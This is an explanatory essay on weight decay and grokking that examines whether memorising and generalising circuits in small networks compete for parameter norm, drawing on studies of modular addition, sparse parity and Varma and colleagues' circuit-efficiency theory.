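# Weight decay and competition among circuits for parameter norm

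## Weight decay, circuits and grokking

Weight decay shrinks every parameter of a neural network slightly at each training step, in proportion to the parameter's size. The parameters are the numbers that determine what the network computes, and training adjusts them gradually to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples. Weight decay goes back at least to 1988 and is still routine. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives 0.1 as the typical decay strength for training language models.

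Small networks trained with weight decay sometimes fit their training examples perfectly while failing on new ones, then start getting new examples right much later. This delayed improvement is called grokking. The usual explanation is that the network contains one mechanism that memorises the examples and another that computes the underlying rule, and that weight decay favours the second because it needs smaller parameters. Researchers often describe this as a competition, but whether anything in the network really competes is less obvious than the word suggests. Explaining why requires a few definitions and a little calculus.

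### Logits, circuits and parameter norm

The networks are classifiers, which pick one answer from a fixed list. For an input $x$, the network outputs a raw score, the logit $o^y(x)$, for each possible answer $y$. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 7 to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

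A circuit is a mechanism inside a network that carries out a computation. The term is often used loosely, but *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) restricts it to mechanisms that run all the way from inputs to logits. Such a circuit would still be a classifier without the rest of the network, with its own logits and error rate. One network can contain several circuits that add to the same logits.

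The parameter norm is the length of the parameter vector $\theta$, $\|\theta\| = \sqrt{\sum_i \theta_i^2}$. One can compute it for the whole network or for the parameters of a single circuit. If circuits A and B use separate parameters, their squared norms add: $\|\theta\|^2 = \|\theta_A\|^2 + \|\theta_B\|^2$. If they share parameters, there is no obvious way to divide the norm between them. This is a problem because circuits in a real network need not use separate parameters.

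### The penalty and the update

Training lowers a single number, the loss. With weight decay written as a penalty, the total loss is

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{data}}(\theta) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\|\theta\|^2,$$

where the data loss $L_{\text{data}}$ measures errors on the training examples and $\alpha$ sets how heavily the size of the parameters counts. Plain gradient descent moves each parameter against the slope of the loss, scaled by a learning rate $\eta$. The slope of the penalty with respect to $\theta_i$ is $\alpha\theta_i$, so one step of training is

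$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{data}}}{\partial \theta_i} + \alpha\theta_i\right) = (1-\eta\alpha)\,\theta_i - \eta\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{data}}}{\partial \theta_i}.$$

The factor $(1-\eta\alpha)$ shrinks every parameter by the same fraction at each step, whichever circuit it belongs to. A parameter stops changing only when the negative gradient of the data loss, $-\partial L_{\text{data}}/\partial\theta_i$, equals $\alpha\theta_i$. If a parameter has no effect on the data loss, its gradient is zero and it decays toward zero.

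The optimiser Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a running measure of how large that parameter's gradients have been, so a weight penalty added to the loss shrinks parameters with large gradients too little. Loshchilov and Hutter's *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017) introduced AdamW, which divides only the data gradient and separately shrinks every parameter by the same fraction. The standard grokking experiments use AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay strength of 1. Each step therefore removes a thousandth of every parameter, and a parameter that gets no gradient from the data halves in about 700 steps.

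Loshchilov and Hutter prove that for adaptive optimisers no choice of $\alpha$ makes decoupled decay equal to the penalty in the total loss. *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (Xie and Li, 2024) shows that if AdamW trains on the full dataset and converges, it ends at a point that satisfies the conditions for a minimum of the data loss under a cap on the size of the largest single parameter. Varma and colleagues use the squared penalty in their theory but AdamW in their experiments. This mismatch is probably harmless for the qualitative argument, but less so for any argument that depends on the exact sum of squares.

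### Why training continues after a perfect score

One might expect learning to stop once the network gets every training example right. It carries on because the usual data loss is cross-entropy, which depends on confidence as well as correctness. For one example with correct answer $y^*$ it equals

$$\log\Big(1 + \sum_{y \neq y^*} e^{\,o^{y} - o^{y^*}}\Big).$$

If the network is right, every exponent in the sum is negative. Multiplying all the logits by some $c > 1$ makes every exponent more negative, so every term shrinks and the loss falls. Varma and colleagues prove this for any classifier with perfect training accuracy. With 113 possible answers and a correct logit that leads each of the others by 5, the loss is about 0.56. A lead of 10 reduces it to 0.005 and a lead of 20 to roughly 0.0000002, although accuracy is 100% in all three cases.

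Larger parameters generally give larger logits, so training on cross-entropy alone keeps increasing the norm. For linear classifiers on linearly separable data, *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that the loss has no minimum at any finite parameter values. The norm goes to infinity, but only as fast as the logarithm of the number of steps. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) reports that in grokking tasks, logits grow so large and losses so small that rounding errors can prevent grokking.

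Weight decay keeps the parameter norm from growing indefinitely. As the correct logit's lead grows, the gain from extra confidence shrinks exponentially, while the penalty rises with the square of the norm, so the two balance at a finite norm. A network with perfect training accuracy can still lower its total loss by producing the same logits with smaller parameters.

Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, give a toy case where one can watch this trade. Their network sees thirty random binary digits and must report whether the first three contain an odd number of ones. The other 27 digits are noise. Training on 1,200 fixed sequences, the network first memorises them, with large weights spread over all thirty digits. The weights on the useless digits then fade, and test accuracy shoots up when decay removes the last of them. Just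 before that the data loss rises slightly, because the network is giving up a little confidence in exchange for smaller weights. (The penalty in this demonstration is on absolute values; the squared penalty left redundant neurons behind.)

### The discovery of grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the phenomenon in *Grokking*. They trained small two-layer transformers to fill in the blanks of tables for operations such as addition or division modulo 97. In their best-known run, they trained the network on half of the division table. Training accuracy was close to perfect within a thousand steps. Accuracy on the hidden half barely improved until 100,000 steps and took close to a million to reach the same level.

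Networks take longer to generalise when they have less training data. For the product of permutations of five objects, with 25–30% of the table available for training, removing another 1% of the data increased the median time to generalisation by 40–50%. Power and colleagues compared several interventions and found that weight decay helped most, more than halving the number of examples needed compared with most of the others. Decaying the weights towards their random initial values instead of zero also helped, but slightly less. They took this to mean that weight decay helps partly, but not only, because near-zero weights suit such tasks.

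According to their appendix, the million-step run that made grokking famous used Adam with no weight decay. Weight decay therefore cannot be strictly necessary for grokking.

Grokking is also sensitive to training settings. Pearce and colleagues trained over a thousand networks on the thirty-digit task and found that with too little weight decay, the network memorises the training data but never generalises. With more decay, it generalises after a delay. With still more, training and test loss fall together, without a delay, and beyond that the network learns nothing.

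### Addition modulo 113

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 50 is 37. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, so researchers can test a network on every pair left out of its training data.

In the standard experiment, reported in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs, about 3,830, for 40,000 passes through the data. An embedding table gives each number a vector of 128 entries, an attention layer combines the two numbers, a layer of 512 neurons processes the result, and an output map produces 113 logits. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%. Test accuracy stayed low until around pass 10,000 and then climbed to nearly 100%. These networks did not grok without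 weight decay or some other form of regularisation (any method of limiting overfitting), which seems to conflict with the run by Power and colleagues that had no decay.

This case is useful because Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds. The network turns each number into angles, using a few key frequencies $\omega_k = 2\pi k/113$, with $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 in their main network. For each key frequency $\omega$, the computation goes as follows.

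1. The embedding places each input on a circle, turning $a$ into $\cos(\omega a)$ and $\sin(\omega a)$, and $b$ into $\cos(\omega b)$ and $\sin(\omega b)$.
2. The attention layer and the neurons add the angles, using the identities $\cos(\omega(a+b)) = \cos(\omega a)\cos(\omega b) - \sin(\omega a)\sin(\omega b)$ and $\sin(\omega(a+b)) = \sin(\omega a)\cos(\omega b) + \cos(\omega a)\sin(\omega b)$. Wrapping around at 113 takes care of itself, since 113 steps make a whole number of turns.
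3. For each candidate answer $c$, the output map rotates back by $\omega c$ to get $\cos(\omega(a+b-c)) = \cos(\omega(a+b))\cos(\omega c) + \sin(\omega(a+b))\sin(\omega c)$.
4. The output map also adds up the results for all the key frequencies, so that, leaving aside a weight on each frequency, the logit is

$$o^c = \sum_{k} \cos\big(\omega_k(a+b-c)\big).$$

If $c$ is the right answer, then $a+b-c$ is a multiple of 113, so every angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine equals 1. For a wrong answer, at least some of the cosines are less than 1.

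A single frequency would be enough to give the right answer the highest score, but using five lets the network widen that answer's lead with a smaller parameter norm. With one frequency, some wrong answer is always next to the correct one on the circle and scores 0.9985 against 1. To turn that gap into a lead of 20, the network would have to multiply the cosine by about 13,000. With the five frequencies above at equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer only about 2.6, so a multiplier of about 8 is enough. Pearce and colleagues give much the same explanation for their own network, where using several frequencies lowers the loss without the larger weights that weight decay would penalize.

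The evidence for this algorithm is good. The sum of cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's logits. Deleting any one key frequency from the logits sharply increases the loss, whereas deleting everything except the key frequencies reduces it by 70%, so the other components were slightly harmful. Later work builds on this result, and *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) treats sparse Fourier circuits for modular addition as established.

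Nobody has a comparable account of the memorising circuit. Varma and colleagues say they do not understand its algorithm, and they estimate its contribution by subtracting the trigonometric part from the logits and treating the remainder as the memorising circuit's. They describe at least two ways to memorise, one that gives $a+b$ and $b+a$ the same answer and another that stores them as unrelated facts. Either way, the circuit has to store something for the particular pairs it was trained on, and it does not help with the unseen pairs, some 8,900 of them in the standard experiment. The trigonometric circuit handles all 12,769 pairs with the same few waves, so it needs nothing more to fit an additional training pair.

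### Three views of the replacement

During training, the trigonometric circuit grows and the memorising circuit disappears. Nanda and colleagues divide this process into memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. Researchers have different explanations for why one circuit replaces the other.

- **Circuits compete for norm.** The memorising and generalising circuits are rivals for a limited supply of parameter norm, a reading in line with the talk of competition in the subtitle of *A Tale of Two Circuits* (2023) and, three years on, in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).
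- **One penalty decides.** There is only the total loss, and lowering it strengthens whichever circuit gets the same logits from less norm, which is the "efficiency" in the title of Varma and colleagues.
- **Norm is not what decides.** Something else in the training dynamics drives grokking, since *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) exhibits a network that groks modular arithmetic without any weight decay while its norm goes up.

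Competition between circuits may be only a figure of speech, because the update rule applies the same decay factor to every parameter, whatever circuit it belongs to. But circuits that feed the same logits do affect each other through the data loss. Once one circuit assigns high probability to the right answer, little gradient is left to maintain the other against decay. It is therefore unclear whether the circuits compete or a single penalty determines which one survives.

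## The view that circuits compete for norm

People who describe grokking as a competition have usually tracked the parts of a network through training and seen some grow while others shrink. They argue that a randomly initialized network already contains weak versions of many solutions. All of them feed the same logits, and weight decay shrinks all of them at every step. A few end up with nearly all the norm, and one can often predict which ones from their initial strength. An ecologist would readily call a similar pattern among organisms competition.

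### A few neurons grow and the rest decay

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, trained networks on sparse parity, a task related to the thirty-digit one described earlier. Every input is a string of 40 entries, each +1 or −1. The label is the product of three of them, and the network has to learn which three. The network has a single layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons, each of which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. It groks when trained on 1,000 strings with a weight decay of 0.01.

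To find out which neurons the predictions depended on at a given point in training, they ranked the neurons by the size of their incoming weights and deleted them from the smallest up for as long as every prediction stayed the same. The remaining neurons form the active subnetwork. It is large during memorisation and shrinks by orders of magnitude as test accuracy jumps, ending at six neurons in three of their five runs and eight in the other two.

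They then tracked those last few neurons over the course of training and compared them with all the remaining neurons and with a random group of the same size. The three groups had similar average norms until shortly before the jump, when the six or eight neurons grew rapidly and the rest slowly decayed. The neurons that dominated during memorisation grew a little and then died out, while the six or eight that replaced them had been nearly inactive until then. The same pattern appeared with a tenth of the weight decay and with four relevant digits instead of three.

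Part of this result follows from the method, because ranking neurons by the size of their weights guarantees that the ones left at the end have large weights. The method does not guarantee the more important findings, that these weights were ordinary in size beforehand and grew rapidly just before the network generalised. Merrill and colleagues believe that the growth in norm causes the takeover, but they did not test this, for example by keeping those neurons' weights small.

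Their use of the hinge loss, $\max(0,\, 1 - f(x)\,y)$, where $f(x)$ is the network's output and $y$ the correct label, suggests how one group's decline could cause the other's growth. The loss is exactly zero for an example once the output has the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1. When this is true of every training example, the data gradient vanishes and only weight decay changes the weights. All the weights shrink, some outputs fall below 1 in magnitude, and the data gradient returns for the neurons that help with those examples. If this happens here, the shrinking of the dense subnetwork creates the gradient that builds the sparse one. The two would then affect each other through the data loss, without competing for a shared supply of norm.

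Training found circuits with six or eight neurons, but never one with four, although four are enough to compute the same function. Three digits have $2^3 = 8$ combinations, so one neuron per combination solves the task, and Merrill and colleagues also found a construction with six. One would expect the four-neuron circuit to win if neurons were competing for places, but it has a larger norm than an eight-neuron circuit can have. In the eight-neuron version, let each neuron have incoming weights of ±½ on the three relevant digits, a bias of −½ and an outgoing weight of ±1. It then outputs 1 for its own combination and 0 for the others, and the squares of its parameters sum to 2, or 16 for the whole circuit. The four-neuron circuit from the paper needs 18 to produce the same outputs, even after one shifts weight between each neuron's input and output to make the total as small as possible.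 That doesn't explain the runs that ended with six neurons, but it fits the idea that circuits compete for norm.

### Fourier frequencies as species

Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, take the ecological comparison furthest. They trained networks on addition modulo 59, with an embedding of 128 entries for each number and two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Modulo 59 there are 29 distinct frequencies, and any embedding, even a random one, is a mixture of the 29 corresponding circles. If $\mathbf{E}_n$ is the embedding of the number $n$, the strength of frequency $k$ is

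$$x_k = \|\mathbf{F}_k\|^2, \qquad \mathbf{F}_k = \sum_{n=0}^{58} e^{-2\pi i k n/59}\,\mathbf{E}_n.$$

The signal of frequency $k$ is $x_k$. At the start, all 29 signals are similar in size. After training, three to five are large and the others are close to zero. In the ecological analogy, the frequencies are the species, and those with a large signal at the end are the survivors.

A frequency with a stronger initial signal is more likely to survive training. Ding and colleagues trained a model 50 times from the same initial embedding, varying the other layers' starting values and the training data, and counted how often each frequency survived. Across ten such embeddings, the correlation between initial signal and survival rate was 0.85. They also boosted or shrank a single frequency in the initial embedding before training. When that frequency was much stronger than the others, it almost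 always survived, and when it was much weaker, it rarely did.

This is the best evidence in the paper, because it shows that the initial signal affects survival rather than merely correlating with it. However, it is better evidence for a head start than for competition, because the test tracks only the altered frequency and not its neighbours. Boosting one frequency should make the others less likely to survive if frequencies compete, but should not affect them if each only has to clear its own threshold.

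In a further test, they gave two frequencies a substantial signal and set the rest to a millionth. The stronger of the two always survived, however strong the runner-up was. The stronger the runner-up was, the more often it survived too. Sometimes a frequency that had started near zero recovered and took the runner-up's place, which competing species don't usually do.

Initial growth matters as well. Ding and colleagues measured how much each signal changed over the first few steps and found that frequencies that shrank less survived more often. A linear classifier given both the initial signal and this early change separated surviving frequencies from the rest with 83.8% accuracy. But with 29 frequencies and three to five survivors, always predicting that a frequency dies would be right 83% to 90% of the time. The classifier's accuracy therefore means little unless they balanced the two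 classes first, and they don't mention doing so.

According to the main text, the frequencies compete for room in the embedding. More of them survive as the embedding grows from 16 to 128 entries per number. The proposed explanation is that once there are at least as many entries per number as there are numbers, even a random embedding contains a perfect circle for every frequency, which later layers can read off with a linear projection. When random embeddings were frozen and only the later layers were trained, test loss did fall sharply at around 59 entries per number. But room in the embedding is a matter of dimensions rather than norm, and this result would make sense even without a penalty on parameter size.

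The evidence about norm comes from an appendix on weight decay. With no decay, all the frequencies survive and the network fails to generalise. As decay increases, the number of surviving frequencies gradually falls. This is the central result for the view that circuits compete for norm, since it shows that fewer frequencies survive when norm is penalised more heavily.

In the species analogy, however, weight decay is more like a death rate than a food supply, because it removes the same fraction of every frequency at each step, regardless of the others. Raising the death rate would leave fewer species alive even if each lived alone in a sealed tank. So the result shows that a frequency must overcome weight decay to survive, but it doesn't show whether one frequency's survival makes this harder for another.

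### What the equations leave of the analogy

Ding and colleagues also tried to fit the interactions directly. Ecologists describe predators and prey with the Lotka–Volterra equations, in which prey $x$ and predators $y$ change as

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \alpha x - \beta xy, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = \delta xy - \gamma y.$$

The product $xy$ stands for encounters between the two. For many species, the general version has a linear term for each species and a product term for each pair:

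$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,x_j + \sum_{j \le l} \beta_{ijl}\,x_j x_l.$$

With 29 frequencies, there are 464 coefficients for every $x_i$. The equations matched the measured rates of change almost perfectly, but this was overfitting. When run forward from the initial signals, the equations accumulated errors and their solution quickly became unstable.

They then dropped all the products and kept

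$$\frac{d\mathbf{x}}{dt} = A\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b},$$

which has 30 coefficients per frequency. This simpler system reproduced the trajectories well. It still did so, with somewhat larger errors, after a method called Lasso had forced most of the entries of $A$ to zero. Among the entries that remained, some were positive, so that one frequency's strength went with another's growth, and others were negative.

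The product terms were what made the model ecological. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, a rival does damage in proportion to the size of the population it damages, and a species that reaches zero stays there. In the linear system, frequency $j$ adds or subtracts $\alpha_{ij}x_j$ however large or small $x_i$ is. It can revive a frequency from zero, as happened in the experiments, and it can push a signal below zero, which is impossible for a squared length. If all the frequencies were drawing on one common resource, one would also expect $A$ to be full of negative entries, since each frequency would hold back all the others. The sparse matrix looks nothing like that. (I would be too quick to rest much on this alone: Lasso tends to keep one of two similar curves and drop the other, so its zeros are weak evidence that two frequencies don't interact.)

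The fit also covers only the first 1,000 of 30,000 steps. By then the gradient on the embedding has almost vanished, and Ding and colleagues say that weight decay dominates after that. This is surely right for the frequencies that die out, but it can't fully explain the survivors. Decay removes half a percent of every parameter per step in their settings, so without any gradient the survivors would halve in about 140 steps and be gone long before the end. Something keeps replenishing them, probably small gradients that AdamW scales up. The equations therefore leave out the long period in which some frequencies persist despite decay and others don't.

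Circuits also cooperate. When Ding and colleagues removed all but one circle from the embedding, the network could not do modular addition. With two circles the loss was still high, and with three it was close to zero. Three is not a strict minimum, since a network that started with only its two strongest frequencies reached a loss of about $10^{-7}$ with just those two. But a network that started with two random frequencies ended with at least three, and one that started with only the strongest frequency revived others until it had four.

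This fits the earlier arithmetic for addition modulo 113, in which a second or third frequency makes the norm already allocated to the first more useful. If the frequencies are like species, they cannot survive alone, and any competition between them starts only once there are enough of them to perform the addition.

### A race inside each neuron

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, look for competition at a smaller scale. Their network has one hidden layer of 512 neurons and adds modulo 23, which allows 11 frequencies. Each neuron's weights start as a random mixture of all 11 frequencies and converge to a single one by the end of training.

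For a given neuron and frequency, let $\alpha$ be the strength of that frequency in the incoming weights and $\beta$ its strength in the outgoing weights. Let $D$ be the misalignment between the two, which is twice the phase of the incoming wave minus the phase of the outgoing one. For small starting weights, and with neurons that square their input instead of applying ReLU, He and colleagues derive

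$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} \approx 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx p\,\alpha^2\cos D, \qquad \frac{dD}{dt} \approx -p\left(4\beta - \frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}\right)\sin D,$$

where $p$ is the modulus. A well-aligned frequency has $\cos D$ close to 1 and grows, and the larger it is, the faster it grows. They prove that if all the frequencies in a neuron start at the same strength, then with high probability the one with the smallest misalignment comes to dominate.

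It is easy to see how decisive a small lead becomes. Take two frequencies that are already aligned, with $\alpha = \sqrt{2}\,\beta$. The equations reduce to $d\beta/dt = 2p\beta^2$, with the solution

$$\beta(t) = \frac{\beta_0}{1 - 2p\beta_0 t}.$$

If one circuit starts 10% weaker than another, it will have grown only ninefold by the time the stronger one has grown a hundredfold, and the stronger one will then be twelve times as large.

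Neither frequency takes anything from the other, because the equations for one frequency contain no term from any other. He and colleagues describe the dynamics as decoupled, though they also speak of frequencies that compete. The frequencies compete only as sprinters in separate lanes do, where one can pull ahead without slowing the others. They are also not competing for norm, because these equations include no weight decay, and the winner pulls ahead before parameter size is penalized.

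In a run with three quarters of the addition table as training data and a decay strength of 2, the network first memorised the training data, while all the frequencies in each neuron grew at different speeds. Weight decay then pruned the weaker frequencies, which had already lost the competition within each neuron. Test loss fell sharply during this stage, though the total norm was still rising. The norm started to fall only after about 10,000 steps.

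A network as a whole can keep every frequency. When He and colleagues trained on the complete table, all 11 frequencies persisted, each in its own group of neurons. They also built networks by hand with 128 neurons of equal strength. The loss was 1.64 with one frequency, averaged 0.029 with four, and was below $10^{-14}$ with all 11. So at a fixed strength per neuron, using more frequencies lowers the loss. Ding and colleagues' networks kept only three to five of 29 frequencies, but the two set-ups differ in architecture, modulus and training data, and it's hard to say which difference is responsible.

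When frequencies compete within a neuron, one doesn't always come to dominate. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) considers one ReLU neuron trained on the full addition table without weight decay. From some random starting points, the neuron switches off permanently before any frequency dominates. From others, it stays on, memorises a single entry of the table, and ends with its weights spread equally over all the frequencies. This doesn't contradict the proof by He and colleagues, which concerns a different activation and very small starting weights, but it shows that training on modular addition doesn't always produce single-frequency neurons.

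### Why the general circuit would win

One hypothesis from early online discussion of grokking is that general circuits win this competition under gradient descent because more training examples reinforce them. A circuit that handles a thousand sums gets a gradient from all of them, whereas one that stores a single sum gets a gradient only from that sum, and weight decay shrinks both at the same rate. "General" here refers to the number of training examples a circuit gets right, so even a circuit that merges two memorised sums counts as more general than two separate ones.

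The data loss is an average over $n$ training examples. If a parameter matters for $m$ of them, and each pulls on it with an average strength $g$, the total pull is $(m/n)\,g$. It balances a decay of $\alpha\theta$ at

$$\theta = \frac{m}{n}\cdot\frac{g}{\alpha}.$$

In the standard experiment with about 3,830 training pairs, a parameter that serves a single pair would, all else being equal, settle at 1/3,830 of the size of one that serves them all. The actual ratio will differ because $g$ rises for examples that the network gets wrong, but the parameter that serves a single pair should clearly still be smaller. The efficiency argument of Varma and colleagues is similar but uses norm instead of reinforcement.

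He and colleagues report a result that seems to fit this hypothesis. Their network first adds the two inputs together, so it processes 3 + 8 and 8 + 3 identically, and a sum that appears in the training data in both orders counts double. After about 1,000 steps, the network had mastered these doubled sums, while its accuracy on sums that appeared in only one order had dropped to zero, though it memorised those later. Twice the reinforcement was enough to determine which examples it learned first, but this result concerns the order of memorisation, not the eventual switch to a general rule.

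*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports an intervention on the balance between gradient and decay, using Adam with the decay term added to the gradient. Rescaling every neuron's gradient to the same length, while leaving its decay alone, changes how the final circuit is distributed over the neurons. Rescaling the decay by the same factor as well restores the original circuit, in which 92 neurons are almost unused. The distribution therefore depends on the ratio of gradient to decay in each neuron. The circuit becomes concentrated during the delay before generalisation and hardly changes afterwards, much as the sparse subnetwork in the parity task emerged at the jump in test accuracy.

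One objection to the reinforcement hypothesis is that a confident memorising circuit leaves little gradient for any other circuit. The hypothesis can therefore hold only if memorisation leaves some error.

Weight decay sees to that. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, prove it for networks with squared loss in which multiplying all parameters by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^D$. They split the target into components and let $\Lambda$ measure how strongly the network's output along one component responds to changes in the parameters. If these responses stay fixed while the network fits the training data, the fraction of the component that remains as error is

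$$\frac{D\lambda}{\Lambda + D\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the suitably normalised decay strength. For a network with one hidden layer, $D$ is 2. A component with $\Lambda = 18\lambda$ keeps a tenth of its error, and one with $\Lambda = 2\lambda$ keeps half. The components that the memorising network represents worst thus have the most error left to learn from.

That error then strengthens the features the network lacks. For a single Fourier component, and under the assumption that correcting an error also makes the network more responsive in that direction, they obtain

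$$\frac{d\Lambda}{dt} \approx -a\sigma - 2\lambda\Lambda,$$

where $a$ is positive and $\sigma$ is the remaining error, which is negative when the output falls short of its target. The theory predicts that the delay before generalisation is inversely proportional to the learning rate times the decay strength, and a grid of several thousand trained networks agreed. Pracher and colleagues also speak of competition, but they mean that the growth of a feature competes with weight decay. Their equation has no second circuit in it.

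## The view that one penalty on the whole network decides

Varma and colleagues explain grokking with two circuits, one that memorises and one that generalises, and a single total loss. The generalising circuit is more efficient, so relying more on it and less on the memorising circuit lowers the penalty without raising the data loss. Gradient descent therefore moves the network towards the generalising circuit, and the explanation requires no special interaction between the two.

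"One penalty decides" is a label for this position, not a phrase from Varma and colleagues' paper, which describes the theory more loosely in words than in mathematics. The paper says that parameter norm is "reallocated" between circuits and that evenly matched circuits compete. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) accordingly summarises the theory as a competition between two circuits with equal training loss. But the mathematics only minimises a single function, whose penalty has a separate term for each circuit.

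### Three ingredients

Varma and colleagues argue that three conditions are together enough to produce grokking.

1. There is a generalising circuit as well as a memorising one. Both fit the training examples, but only the generalising circuit gets new examples right.
2. The generalising circuit is more efficient, meaning that it reaches the same training loss with a smaller norm.
3. The generalising circuit develops more slowly, so the memorising circuit dominates early in training.

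Davies, Langosco and Krueger, in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (2023), had already attributed grokking to a generalising circuit that develops slowly but is favoured by the network's inductive biases, meaning anything that inclines training towards some solutions over others. Varma and colleagues call this the most closely related work. The main difference is that they replace the unspecified bias with efficiency, which makes the theory much easier to test, because one can measure norms and logits, and leads to predictions about the size of the training set.

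The paper takes the observation that the generalising circuit develops slowly from Nanda and colleagues. It doesn't explain why this happens, and lists the cause among the open questions. Its account also requires that there be no circuits of intermediate speed and efficiency, since otherwise test accuracy would rise gradually as each one took over from the last.

### A simulation with two circuits

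To check that the three ingredients suffice, Varma and colleagues built a model so simple that it has no neurons. Each circuit is a fixed lookup table. The generalising table gives a logit of 1 to the right answer on every input and 0 to the other 112 answers. The memorising table does the same on the training inputs, but on each test input it gives the 1 to a wrong answer. The logits of the whole model are

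$$o^y(x) = w_G\,o_G^y(x) + w_M\,o_M^y(x),$$

and training changes only the two weights, $w_G$ and $w_M$. On a test input, the right answer has a logit of $w_G$ and the memorised wrong answer has a logit of $w_M$, so the model gets new examples right once $w_G$ exceeds $w_M$.

They control the speed of learning by making each weight a product of two factors, such as $w_G = w_{G1}w_{G2}$, and training the factors. The gradient on one factor is proportional to the other, so a product of small factors grows slowly. Both first factors start at zero, so both weights do too. The second factor starts at 1 for the memorising circuit and 0.005 for the generalising one. On the first step, the memorising weight therefore grows $1/0.005^2 = 40{,}000$ times as much.

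To set the efficiencies, they give each table a norm, $P$, which is the circuit's parameter norm when its weight is 1. They set $P$ to 1 for the generalising circuit and 2 for the memorising one. With these values, the model reproduces grokking. Training loss falls first, the generalising circuit starts to grow noticeably around step 2,500, and then test loss falls as the memorising circuit shrinks.

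If the two circuits learn at equal speeds, test loss falls at the same time as training loss. If the generalising circuit has a norm of 4 instead of 1, it is less efficient than the memorising circuit and test loss stays high. Varma and colleagues did not run the model without a generalising circuit, but test loss would obviously stay high there too, since no circuit would give the right answers on test inputs.

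The simulation shows that the explanation is coherent, but it is weak evidence about real networks because its designers chose the efficiencies and speeds. They acknowledge this and present the simulation as a check on the three ingredients, not as a quantitative model of grokking.

### How the minimum divides the weight

Varma and colleagues also prove a theorem (D.4) that describes the minimum of the total loss in this kind of model for any number of circuits.

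Scaling up a circuit increases its parameter norm. In a network with $\kappa$ layers, ReLU neurons and no biases, multiplying every parameter by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^\kappa$. Multiplying every parameter by $w^{1/\kappa}$ therefore multiplies the output by $w$ and the norm by $w^{1/\kappa}$. A circuit with weight $w_i$ has norm $w_i^{1/\kappa}P_i$, where $P_i$ is its norm at weight 1. The theorem treats a circuit with a smaller $P_i$ as more efficient. The ratio of logits to norm would be a more natural definition of efficiency, but it changes as the circuit's weight grows.

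Suppose that all the circuits produce the same logits on the training examples. The data loss then depends only on the sum of the weights, $W = \sum_i w_i$, and the total loss is

$$L_{\text{data}}(W) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_i w_i^{2/\kappa}P_i^2.$$

For a given $W$, the data loss is the same however the circuits divide the weight, so the best division is the one with the smallest sum of squared norms.

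If $\kappa < 2$, the exponent $2/\kappa$ is greater than 1, so a circuit's penalty rises faster than its weight. The first small amount of weight on any circuit is almost free, and it pays to use all of them. At the best division, moving a little weight from one circuit to another cannot change the penalty, so the slope $\frac{2}{\kappa}w_i^{2/\kappa-1}P_i^2$ must be the same for every circuit. Solving for $w_i$ gives

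$$w_i \propto P_i^{-2\kappa/(2-\kappa)}.$$

The simulation uses $\kappa = 1.2$, which makes the exponent $-2.4/0.8 = -3$. With norms of 1 and 2, the weights are in the ratio $1$ to $1/8$, so the generalising circuit supplies eight ninths of the logits. The squared norm also splits 8 to 1, since the generalising circuit's share is proportional to $8^{5/3}\times 1 = 32$ and the memorising circuit's to $1^{5/3}\times 4 = 4$. The two ratios match because each circuit's squared norm is proportional to its weight at the minimum, as multiplying the common slope by $w_i$ shows.

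Keeping a little of the less efficient circuit lowers the penalty. At the same total weight, the 8-to-1 mixture has about 8% less squared norm than the generalising circuit alone. The memorising circuit alone would have more than four times the mixture's squared norm.

If $\kappa > 2$, the exponent is less than 1, so each further unit of weight on a circuit adds less to the penalty than the one before. The penalty is therefore smallest when all the weight is on the most efficient circuit. At exactly $\kappa = 2$, every unit of weight on circuit $i$ adds the same amount, $P_i^2$, and the most efficient circuit again gets all the weight. As $\kappa$ rises toward 2, the ratio of the weights grows quickly. For circuits with norms of 1 and 2, it is 4 to 1 at $\kappa = 1$, 64 to 1 at $\kappa = 1.5$ and 262,144 to 1 at $\kappa = 1.8$.

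With the simulation's values, including its penalty strength of 0.005, the memorising circuit alone would settle at a weight of about 7.4 and a squared norm of about 113. After the switch, at the minimum with both circuits, the combined weight is about 8.8 and the squared norm about 35. The model becomes more confident on the training examples while its norm falls by almost half, and the total loss drops from 0.35 to 0.10. Minimising the loss determines both the total norm and how the circuits divide it, so the derivation does not fix in advance an amount of norm for them to share.

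With the same numbers, a gradient remains once the model has memorised: at a weight of 7.4, the data loss would still fall by about 0.06 for each extra unit of weight. For the memorising circuit, the increase in the penalty exactly cancels this gain. The generalising circuit gets the same gain, but almost no penalty offsets it while that circuit's weight is near zero. The generalising circuit therefore keeps growing. Its growth is exponential at first because each of its two factors grows at a rate proportional to the other.

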